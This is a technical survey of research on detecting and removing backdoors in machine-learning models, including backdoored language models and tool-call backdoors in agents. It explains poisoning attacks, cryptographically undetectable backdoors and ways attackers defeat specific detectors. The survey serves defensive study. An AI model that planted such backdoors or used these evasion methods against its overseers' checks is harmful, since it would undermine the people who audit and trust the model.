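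The VC dimension also governs how many examples a learner needs. In the standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution and labelled by an unknown function from the class. For every function in the class and every distribution, it must output a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, is wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of new inputs. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner does this in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε′ and 1/δ′.

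For a class with VC dimension *d*, and a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the constant between roughly 1/2 and 15: some defender always wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and some attacker holds every defender to 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2 or to a coin toss, whichever is higher. The defender's confidence therefore tends to certainty exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/*d*.

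The defence adapts a voting method from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022). To check the function's output on the suspicious input, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function, and uses them to predict that output. They repeat this with fresh samples, take a majority vote, and reject the input if the vote differs from the function's output.

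Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the attacker may change one input in a million. Each sample holds 200,000 inputs and has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. A prediction from an unaltered sample is wrong with probability at most 10 in 200,001. With enough votes, the altered samples almost certainly stay in the minority, and the defender wins at least 99.985% of the time. Larger samples would improve each prediction but would also include more altered answers. This is why *d* and ε appear as a product.

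The matching attack works when the class is flexible enough to shatter *d* inputs, meaning that it contains a function for every pattern of answers on them. The attacker can concentrate the distribution on those inputs and flip the answer only on the trigger. The altered pattern also belongs to the class, so it looks no more suspicious than the original.

Modern networks are very flexible. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show that ReLU networks with *W* weights and *L* layers can reach a VC dimension of order *WL* log(*W*/*L*). Their general bounds don't specify the constants, but the formulas for one explicit construction give a 53-layer network with a billion weights and a VC dimension of about ten billion. That network is unusual because almost all of its weights are in the first layer.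 A cautious estimate of the VC dimension *d* of a billion-weight network might be one per weight, or *d* = 10⁹.

With a trigger that affects one input in a million, *d*ε is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000. The formula for the guaranteed probability of winning gives 1 − 15,000, which is meaningless, so the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. The attacker's bound also falls to a coin toss, since (*d* − 1)ε/2 is about 500. A 99% guarantee would require a trigger rarer than one input in 1.5 trillion. With a one-in-a-million trigger, the guarantee reaches 99% only for classes with a VC dimension of 666 or less.

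This calculation removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that triggers in real networks are hard to spot. The VC dimension reflects everything the weights could represent, and the attack needs a distribution in which the labels of some inputs give no information about the label of another. Networks can learn to classify photographs of road signs, so the labels of some photographs must give information about the labels of others.

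Christiano and colleagues offer another defence, in which the defender draws one function at random from the class, favouring those that agree closely with the given function, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. In the worst case, this is less reliable than voting by a logarithmic factor. But the defender can measure how accurate such draws are for their particular model, and may get a useful guarantee even when the worst-case bound guarantees nothing. For neural networks, the researchers hope that adding random noise to the weights can approximate the draw, but they do not present this as a tested method.

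### Defenders with limited time

The optimal voting defence takes exponential time because the predictor it uses does. If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use an efficient learner instead, and the same proof still works. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability, provided the trigger is rarer than one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. The defence still takes a lot of computation, since the proof uses 922 separately trained predictors for 99% confidence.

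A defender can sometimes do much better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. For example, a decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it arrives at a leaf holding the answer. A leaf reached after checking *k* different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs. An attacker who may change the answer on very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf, and the defender can measure a leaf's depth.

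To get 99% confidence on a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the defender flags any input for which the tree reads 17 or more bits before reaching a leaf. In a clean tree, each leaf that deep receives fewer than one input in 100,000, so together they cause false alarms on less than 1% of inputs. If the attacker has changed the tree's output on fewer than one input in ten billion, at least 99% of random triggers reach a leaf that deep. The check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. They know of no algorithm that efficiently learns such trees from random examples alone.

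Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits is not efficiently defendable, even though the defender can inspect the circuit. The original function in their proof is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, he "punctures" the key, so that it can still be used to compute every other output but reveals nothing about the output on the trigger. He then writes the wrong output for the trigger into the program and obfuscates it again.

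The proof that the defender fails uses a third program, which has the punctured key but stores the correct answer for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscation prevents any efficient test from distinguishing the two. It differs from the backdoored program only in one stored bit, and no efficient test can use the punctured key to determine what that bit should be. The defender therefore cannot efficiently distinguish the original from the backdoored program.

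The two functions disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ. Circuits with polynomial-length descriptions have polynomial VC dimension, so this disagreement is rare enough for the statistical guarantee to apply, and a defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed. The obstacle is purely computational, and it exists only if the defender lacks the original key, since anyone with the key could spot the wrong answer at once.

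Christiano and colleagues leave a wide gap between these results. For instance, nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, which no efficient algorithm can learn if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

### Attackers who control only the labels

The obfuscation attack requires an attacker who writes the function himself. Kaneko considers an attacker who can teach the model a trigger rule only through examples. The rule *V* assigns 1 to triggers and 0 to all other inputs. The attacker runs a public training procedure on a sample *S* of inputs labelled by *V*. No other part of the procedure, including the architecture, settings and random numbers, depends on *V*. The training inputs must come from the distribution on which the attacker later measures success.

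Suppose the finished model misses a fraction *a* of triggers and wrongly produces the target output on a fraction *b* of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the attacker's procedure is then itself a learner for *V*. The proof is short:

- Given *S*, run the training procedure to get the model.
- To classify a new input *x*, run the model on it. Answer "trigger" if it produces the target output and "not a trigger" otherwise. Call this classifier *h*.
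- Everything *h* contains about *V* came from *S*, so *h* is a rule learned from labelled examples in the ordinary sense.
- *h* is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires, so

Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] = *a* · Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + *b* · Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0] ≤ max(*a*, *b*).

If training and running the model both take polynomial time, the learner also runs in polynomial time. For example, a backdoor that fails to activate on 10% of triggers and activates on 4% of other inputs yields a classifier that is wrong on 7% of inputs when half of them are triggers.

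A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient attacker can install it through labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A key stored in the weights could have reached them only through the labels, and a defender with full access can read a key supplied with the input.

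Because this result compares against the attacker's own sample, it is more useful for large models than a bound based on VC dimension. With *d* = 10⁹ and a 5% error rate, the usual formula *d*/ε′ gives an estimate of about 20 billion examples. The attackers in Kaneko's experiments used at most a few tens of thousands.

The lemma nearly restates its definitions, so its value depends on how many real attacks fit them. Pasting a sticker onto training images and changing their labels fits, because the attacker may choose a distribution in which many inputs carry the sticker, but optimising the training inputs against a secret key does not. Kaneko's classification of earlier work contains no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness in this second way, though the lemma doesn't rule one out.

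### The lemma on real language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were sequences of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned each model to output a fixed hostile sentence for trigger sequences, and mixed in nine times as much ordinary instruction data. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of labelled sequences to classify them as triggers or non-triggers.

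Both trigger rules multiply each integer by a secret weight, add up the results and check whether the sum, modulo 1,024, is at least 512. In the learnable rule, all but one of the weights are zero, so it depends only on whether the integer in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is an instance of learning with rounding, a problem on which cryptographers base encryption, though with far more than 16 weights. At this size, the rule is hard mainly for gradient-based training, which both sides used.

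The accuracies below average the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the four models.

| Poisoned triggers | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
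| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

As the lemma predicts, the attacker and defender improve together on the learnable rule, and neither improves on the hard rule. The test is slightly more demanding than the proof because the defender did not rerun the attacker's procedure. The results were similar for three published text attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. Attacker accuracies averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and defender accuracies averaged 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

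Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on the sequences they had trained on, because they had memorised individual triggers without learning the rule. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation, since the attacker cannot produce new triggers when a defender blocks the old ones. The memorised triggers might be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor only a few times.

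Another experiment varied the source of the defender's labelled examples. The trigger consisted of *k* fixed strings, and the backdoor activated only when all of them appeared in the text. With correct labels, the attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error for every *k* from 1 to 10. Kaneko then removed the correct labels. The defender instead used PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method, to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, inserted these into texts, and labelled each text by whether the model produced the hostile sentence.

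For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the correct ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, or about one step up the scale of sample sizes (100, 300, 1,000 and so on). At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most failed. Only the source of the labelled sample had changed, so the difficulty was in obtaining good examples rather than in learning from them.

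Even this defender knew the hostile target sentence in advance, which a buyer would not, and used that knowledge to search for inputs that make the sentence more likely.

Kaneko's result is limited mainly by the defender's access to good examples. Suppose the trigger is one secret sequence of 16 integers, each with 1,024 possible values, hidden somewhere in a longer input. A defender with a handful of triggered inputs could easily reconstruct the rule by finding the sequence they share, but a defender with none would face 1,024¹⁶ = 2¹⁶⁰ candidates. The lemma does not distinguish between these cases because it assumes the defender has representative labelled triggers.

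For the same reason, it concerns reconstruction and not detection. Someone who holds a representative set of correctly labelled triggers already knows that there is a backdoor, whereas a bank deciding whether to accept a loan classifier does not yet know whether it has one. The paper is also a single-author preprint. The lemma is simple enough for readers to verify themselves, but the experiments still need independent replication.

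### Detectors that must work for every attack

The closest thing to a general result on detecting data poisoning is mostly negative. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who replaces part of the training data with samples from another distribution before someone trains a model on it in the normal way. The detector receives the model and some clean data and must decide whether the attacker interfered.

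An easier version of the task gives the detector the training data itself and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. A universal detector would have to work for every clean distribution and every backdoor distribution that differs enough from it. Even in the easier version, no such detector exists if the data can take infinitely many values. For each detector, there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing, however much computing power it has. The original task is harder, so the result holds there too.

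If the data can take only finitely many values, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set, which grows with the square root of the number of possible values. Pichler and colleagues calculate this minimum for an error rate of 10% and distributions that overlap by only 0.1%. A universal detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about 10. Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when the set of possible values is small enough relative to the training set.

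These numbers are enormous because they count every arrangement of grey pixels as a possible MNIST image. Nearly all of these arrangements look like static. A universal detector must cope with clean data of that kind, but nobody needs it to. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attack.

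The attack in this theorem depends on the detector, whereas a single cryptographic construction defeats all efficient detectors. Such a detector-specific attack may be simple. In one example, the detector tests whether the data have the expected spread along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of half the data and shifts the points so that the distribution along that direction stays the same. This changes the classifier, but the data still pass the test. The attack would be much harder without knowing the direction, so the result matters mainly for detectors that attackers can study in advance.

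### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older idea for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error soon becomes tiny, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

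The corresponding defence for a machine-learning model applies when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input *x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with *x*, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its answers at these two points are probably good, and the defender extrapolates linearly from them to estimate the answer at *x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate as the final answer. The defence needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

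Another defence averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input *x*. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model everywhere near *x*, which barely reduces overall accuracy. That attack achieves little here because most points on the line are far from *x*.

The defence works even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect, because its security assumption is about the true answers rather than the model. The defender must know that these answers are nearly linear. The model must also be accurate on average, but the defender can check that with a modest number of labelled samples. The roles are almost the reverse of those in the defendability game, because here nature supplies the distribution of inputs and the attacker chooses the input to corrupt. In return, the defender accepts an answer that is accurate on average and nearly independent of the attacker's choices,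 but that may differ from the one the untampered model would have given.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of problem. When a few strong patterns dominate the true answers, as in shallow decision trees or functions that depend on only a few input bits, the defender can produce an entire clean model. When the answers follow a polynomial, the defender can again correct one input at a time.

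Correcting the model's answers reduces their accuracy. In the basic linear method, the error grows in proportion to the number of input variables, so with 100 variables the supplied model's error must be at most 1/2,000 of the user's tolerance. The attacker can still steer the answer within that tolerance. If the true labels contain only harmless random noise, a refined version removes any systematic bias and makes the error grow more slowly. For polynomials of degree *k* in *n* variables, the error can grow by a factor of order (*nk*²)ᵏ. With 100 variables and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the supplied model would have to be almost perfect for the corrected answer to be useful.

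## Detection from a model's weights

The guarantees described so far rarely apply to an ordinary image classifier downloaded from someone else. The attacker may have picked the trigger by hand, the correct outputs are far from a linear function of the inputs, and nobody has supplied labelled triggers. But the user does have the weights, and the fastest detectors in the TrojAI programme used only these, without running the network on any input. They computed a list of numbers from the weights and passed it to a separate classifier trained on networks labelled clean or backdoored.

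### Why poisoning might leave a mark

Learning to respond to a trigger changes a network's weights. Reese and colleagues describe a simple sign of this change in the final layer of image classifiers, and a team at the University of California San Diego used that sign to detect backdoors. The final layer has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies a picture's features by the weights in each row, adds up the products, and picks the class with the highest total. In most common architectures, these features are never negative. If a trigger must work on any picture, the target class needs the highest total whatever the other features are, so training builds up positive weights in its row. This makes the sum of that row unusually large compared with the others.

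The team looked for such a row with Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, nine with row sums spread from 1.0 to 2.0 and one with a sum of 3.5. Then

Q = (3.5 − 2.0) / (3.5 − 1.0) = 0.6,

which exceeds the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values at 95% confidence.

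This test can run on a single network, but labelled networks still help to set the threshold, because row sums naturally vary more in some architectures and datasets than in others. The reasoning also assumes a trigger that works on every class. A trigger that only has to turn stop signs into speed-limit signs constrains the target's row much less.

### Why raw weights are hard to compare

A more general detector would learn from examples what poisoned weights look like. The trouble is that a network has thousands to billions of weights, while a typical TrojAI round supplied only one to three hundred labelled networks. Most weights also have no fixed meaning. If someone swaps two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the list of weights changes but the network computes exactly the same function. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025)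 writes this as

*f*(*x*, π(θ)) = *f*(*x*, θ),

where θ stands for the weights and π for any reordering of the neurons within hidden layers.

A layer of 100 neurons has 100! possible orderings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. When two networks start training from different random weights, neurons with similar roles usually end up in different positions, so the 4,017th weight of one network usually doesn't correspond to the 4,017th weight of the other. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose without affecting the backdoor.

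### Statistics and spectra

The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) avoided the problem by computing quantities that mostly do not depend on the order of the weights. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, its detector calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, median, spread, skewness and entropy of the weights, along with several measures of their overall size.

It also treats each layer as a matrix and computes the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each main direction. Reordering the rows or columns leaves these values unchanged. The stable rank summarizes them as the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. A matrix with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 36/9 = 4, whereas one with 6, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 39/36, or about 1.1. A layer that responds very strongly to one pattern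 would have a lower stable rank, more like the second matrix. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, and the singular values depend on how the analyst flattens it into a matrix.

A standard classifier, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted decision trees, then learns from the labelled networks which combinations of these features indicate a backdoor. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) had applied a similar method to image classifiers and object detectors, using features from independent vector analysis.

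ICSI's detector had an AUROC of 0.95 or more in five of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues give its results. It was also fast in six of those rounds, processing all the networks in less than 50 minutes. In the other, an object-detection round, it computed singular values for a great many blocks of weights and took about 34 hours.

Its probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. In the third malware round, the AUROC was 0.72, but the cross-entropy loss was 0.97, worse than constant guessing. Reese and colleagues attribute high losses like this to the detector's occasional, very confident mistakes.

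### Features learned by an order-blind network

SRI International let a neural network find the features, but built it so that reordering the neurons of the suspect network could not affect its answer. The underlying mathematics is easiest to see with three numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. A general formula with constant, linear and quadratic terms has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If the result must stay the same however the three numbers are ordered, all the linear coefficients must be equal. The quadratic ones can take only two values, one for squares and one for products of different numbers. The formula reduces to

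*y* = *a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + (*c*₀ − *c*₁) Σ*x*ᵢ² + *c*₁ (Σ*x*ᵢ)².

It has four coefficients no matter how many numbers there are, and computing it takes time proportional to the count of numbers rather than to the square of that count. Weight matrices need more complicated sums because their rows and columns can be reordered separately. SRI's detector alternates such sums with ordinary trainable layers.

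In most rounds, SRI gave this detector two 100-bin histograms for each layer, one of the weights and one of the eigenvalues. It also made the detector ignore the order of the layers, hoping it would work on architectures it wasn't trained on. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. SRI suspects that the order of the layers matters and that the histograms discard too much information.

The PDF malware classifiers were small enough for SRI to feed in their raw weights instead of histograms, which raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80. This was impractical for larger networks, because ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, only ten million in all, needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The improvement supports the idea of learning features from the weights, but ICSI's hand-picked statistics reached an AUROC of 0.99 in the same round.

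SRI did better on two rounds by analyzing gradients instead of weights. The gradients, computed on inputs carrying candidate triggers, show how the network's error would respond to a small change in each weight. The AUROC rose to 0.91 for the PDF classifiers and from 0.68 to 0.90 for image classification, but it was 0.51 in a harder object-detection round. This variant also lacks the main convenience of weight analysis, because someone first has to find inputs that might activate the backdoor.

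### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* takes the most direct approach, which is to list the weights and look for a flat boundary between clean and backdoored networks. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the main version has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from those of each network, and rescale each block of weights.
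2. Fit a small classifier to each block separately, and keep the 25 blocks that give the best AUROC.
3. Within those blocks, calculate the AUROC that each weight achieves alone, and keep the 1,000 weights furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the weights that remain. If *T* is the list of these weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is 1/(1 + e^−(*W*·*T* + *b*)), where *W* and *b* are fitted.

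The table shows the AUROC for all three approaches. For SRI, it gives the better of the results from histograms and raw weights, and for the linear classifier, the result from the main version.

| TrojAI round | ICSI: statistics and spectra | SRI: order-blind network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, language tasks | – | 0.77 | – |
| 10, object detection | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
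| 12, malware (PDF) | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| 17, malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware | 0.72 | – | – |

The linear classifier's main version works without accounting for the order of the neurons because many TrojAI networks began as copies of the same public model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a new task, changes the weights only a little, so corresponding neurons stay in the same positions. Subtracting the public model's weights then leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. Without this subtraction, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

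For networks that started from different random weights, the linear method must also sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest before using them as features. The sorted weights are in effect a very detailed histogram, so they do not depend on the order of the neurons, but they also lose all information about which weight belongs to which connection.

| Networks | Starting weights | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
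|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | mostly pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | mostly pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | mostly pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

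Sorting helps where the positions carry no information, but otherwise it hurts. The losses in round 11 are hard to reconcile with another result in the final report, in which both versions score 0.99 on the round as a whole. The 2022 figures are averages over several trials, with test sets of only about 25 networks each.

TrojAI's organisers knew that weight analysis is much easier when models share a starting point, so they trained networks from scratch where they could. They fine-tuned existing models for all the language models, because training those from scratch was too expensive. In practice, a buyer has the same advantage if the supplier fine-tuned a well-known public model, because the buyer can subtract the original model's weights, but not if the supplier trained its own.

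### One suspect model and no reference set

As the programme went on, TrojAI supplied fewer labelled networks, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored. Reese and colleagues count a method based on distillation among the most successful at working with so little data. The defender creates a comparison group by training several student networks to imitate the suspect network, the teacher. A statistical test then compares the L1 norms (sums of absolute values) of the teacher and its students. A backdoored teacher differs from its students in a way the test can detect.

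This is probably because the backdoor stays inactive on ordinary inputs, so the students have no examples to learn it from. They would then approximate a clean network with the same ordinary abilities. An L1 norm of the weights ignores the order of the neurons, so the comparison would work even if the students arranged their neurons differently.

A defender without a reference set would still need inputs similar to those the network normally handles, although the teacher can label them. The defender would also need to train several students, which for a large language model would take far more computation than calculating statistics from its weights. Setting a threshold would be the hardest part, because even a clean teacher will differ somewhat from its students, having learned from different data and without imitating another network. Comparing the students with one another shows only how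 much students vary. To measure how far a clean teacher normally differs from its students, the defender would need some clean teachers, which amounts to a small reference set. Reese and colleagues give no scores for the method in their conclusions, so its false-alarm rate is an open question.

### Where the mark fades

ICSI held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and found that detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A network that needs all its weights for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one changes the weights noticeably, while a much larger network doing the same task can spread the backdoor over many small changes. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* likewise warns that signs of poisoning may be fundamentally hard to find in networks with far more capacity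 than their task requires.

A backdoor's signature can become statistically insignificant as a layer grows. Suppose a backdoor raises 1,000 weights by one standard deviation each, and the detector measures the average weight. In a layer of 10,000 weights, the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations, which is ten times its random variation of about 0.01. In a layer of 100 million weights, the same backdoor raises the average by 0.00001, which is a tenth of its random variation of 0.0001. Real detectors combine many statistics, but any statistic that averages over a layer has this problem.

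Reese and colleagues warn, however, that ICSI's comparison by size mixes several effects. Backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others of similar size, and a larger network yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled networks to learn from. Reese and colleagues' tables of weight-analysis scores end at round 18, before the programme reached language models with billions of parameters, so they don't show how fast scores decline at that scale.

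When few labelled networks are available, many irrelevant weights can separate clean from backdoored networks by chance. The language-model round of April 2024 came with 12 labelled networks. If six had backdoors, a weight unrelated to the backdoor would have a 2 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. In a model with 7 billion weights, about 15 million irrelevant weights would pass this test by chance, and a detector that picks the most informative weights could not distinguish them from the real signature. More networks would reduce the problem but not remove it. With 60 clean and 60 backdoored networks and a million irrelevant weights, the 1,000 that best separated the groups by chance would each have an apparent AUROC of at least 0.67 or at most 0.33.

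The labelled networks must also resemble the ones under test. The linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 in the object-detection round with two architectures and one dataset. In the later round, which had three architectures and several datasets, all versions of the classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The later round had 121 labelled networks and the earlier one had 144, but this difference is too small to explain the drop. In round 15, 120 networks with three architectures were enough for an AUROC of 0.97. The variety of training data seems a likelier cause, though the rounds also differed in other ways.

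Ordinary training settings can also produce weight patterns that resemble a backdoor's signature. Reese and colleagues found that detectors of all types were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. *SilentCall* (2026), for example, studies language-model agents with hidden tool-call backdoors. It compares each block of weights in a fine-tuned model with the same block in the original, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The backdoored models trained for 398 steps and the benign ones for 200, because the poisoned dataset was about twice as large. Longer training can move weights further even when the data are harmless.

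*SilentCall* also compares the backdoored models at step 199 with the benign ones at step 200 to separate the two effects. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, the backdoored model's weights had moved only 1.04 to 1.05 times as far as the benign model's, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The thresholds are based on a single benign run and apply only to that training recipe.

Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, the buyer gets only a probability that it has a backdoor, with no trigger to demonstrate it. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models with little computation, then searching the suspicious ones for a trigger.

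### Why these scores are compatible with the white-box theorem

A weight detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has learned to distinguish networks that the test team trained on clean data from networks that the team trained on poisoned data. Ordinary training on poisoned data adjusts the weights to reduce error, not to hide the poisoning, so the resulting weights need not resemble those of a clean network.

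The cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues differs in this respect. Its attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution chosen because no efficient test can tell it from the honest one. The theorem would cover ICSI's detector even if it had thousands of labelled examples of both versions, since calculating singular values and training decision trees take only polynomial time. If the cryptographic assumption holds, the detector's AUROC must approach 0.5 as the networks grow. The same applies to the ReLU version. If singular values revealed its secret direction of extra variance, they would also solve the sparse PCA problem efficiently.

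A weight detector would contradict the impossibility theorems only if it succeeded on networks built in one of these ways, at sizes where the hidden problem is hard. None of the scores above come from such a test. Reese and colleagues themselves describe detection with few or no labelled networks as theoretically very challenging, especially against cryptographically secure backdoors.

Within a single family of training procedures, backdoors with different triggers can leave similar marks on a model's weights. In a controlled experiment with 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the linear method with sorted weights exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 after training on only 20 networks. It reached up to 0.99 even when the training networks had one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the test networks had another, such as a watermark. But changing the trigger picture is a much smaller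 step than installing the backdoor through tampered random draws instead of poisoned data.

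## Detection by reconstructing the trigger

A buyer needs a trigger to demonstrate a backdoor, and trigger inversion is a search for one. The defender looks for a pattern that makes the suspect network behave as if triggered, and flags the network if an unusually small pattern is enough. The search requires the network, some clean inputs and a lot of computing time, but its basic form needs no reference set.

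### Neural Cleanse

Most of these methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which uses the size of the trigger to detect a backdoor. If a sticker makes a network classify any road sign as a speed-limit sign, then changing only the area under the sticker is enough to get that answer. In a clean network, getting that answer for every picture should require a much larger change. The defender can therefore estimate, for each class, the smallest change that moves all pictures into it, and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

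A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask *m* gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 that determines how far the pattern replaces the original picture *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern covers it completely. To test class *y*, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

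ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ‖*m*‖₁

over a set of clean pictures. Here *f* is the suspect network, and the loss ℓ is low when the network assigns the altered pictures to class *y*. The size penalty ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, so a mask that fully covers 16 pixels and leaves the rest alone has size 16. Without this penalty, the search could simply paste a complete picture of a speed-limit sign over everything. Wang and colleagues adjust its weight λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

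The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the mask and pattern instead. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the search has to run once for every class. It produces one mask size per class, as in this invented network with ten classes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
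| Mask size | 82 | 95 | 71 | 88 | 104 | 79 | 16 | 91 | 76 | 99 |
| Distance from median | 3 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 19 | 6 | 69 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The median size is 85. The median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 9.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 14.1. Class 6 lies 69 below the median, so its anomaly index is 69/14.1 = 4.9. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so it identifies class 6 as the target.

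Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the attacked class but also wrongly flagged 23 others.

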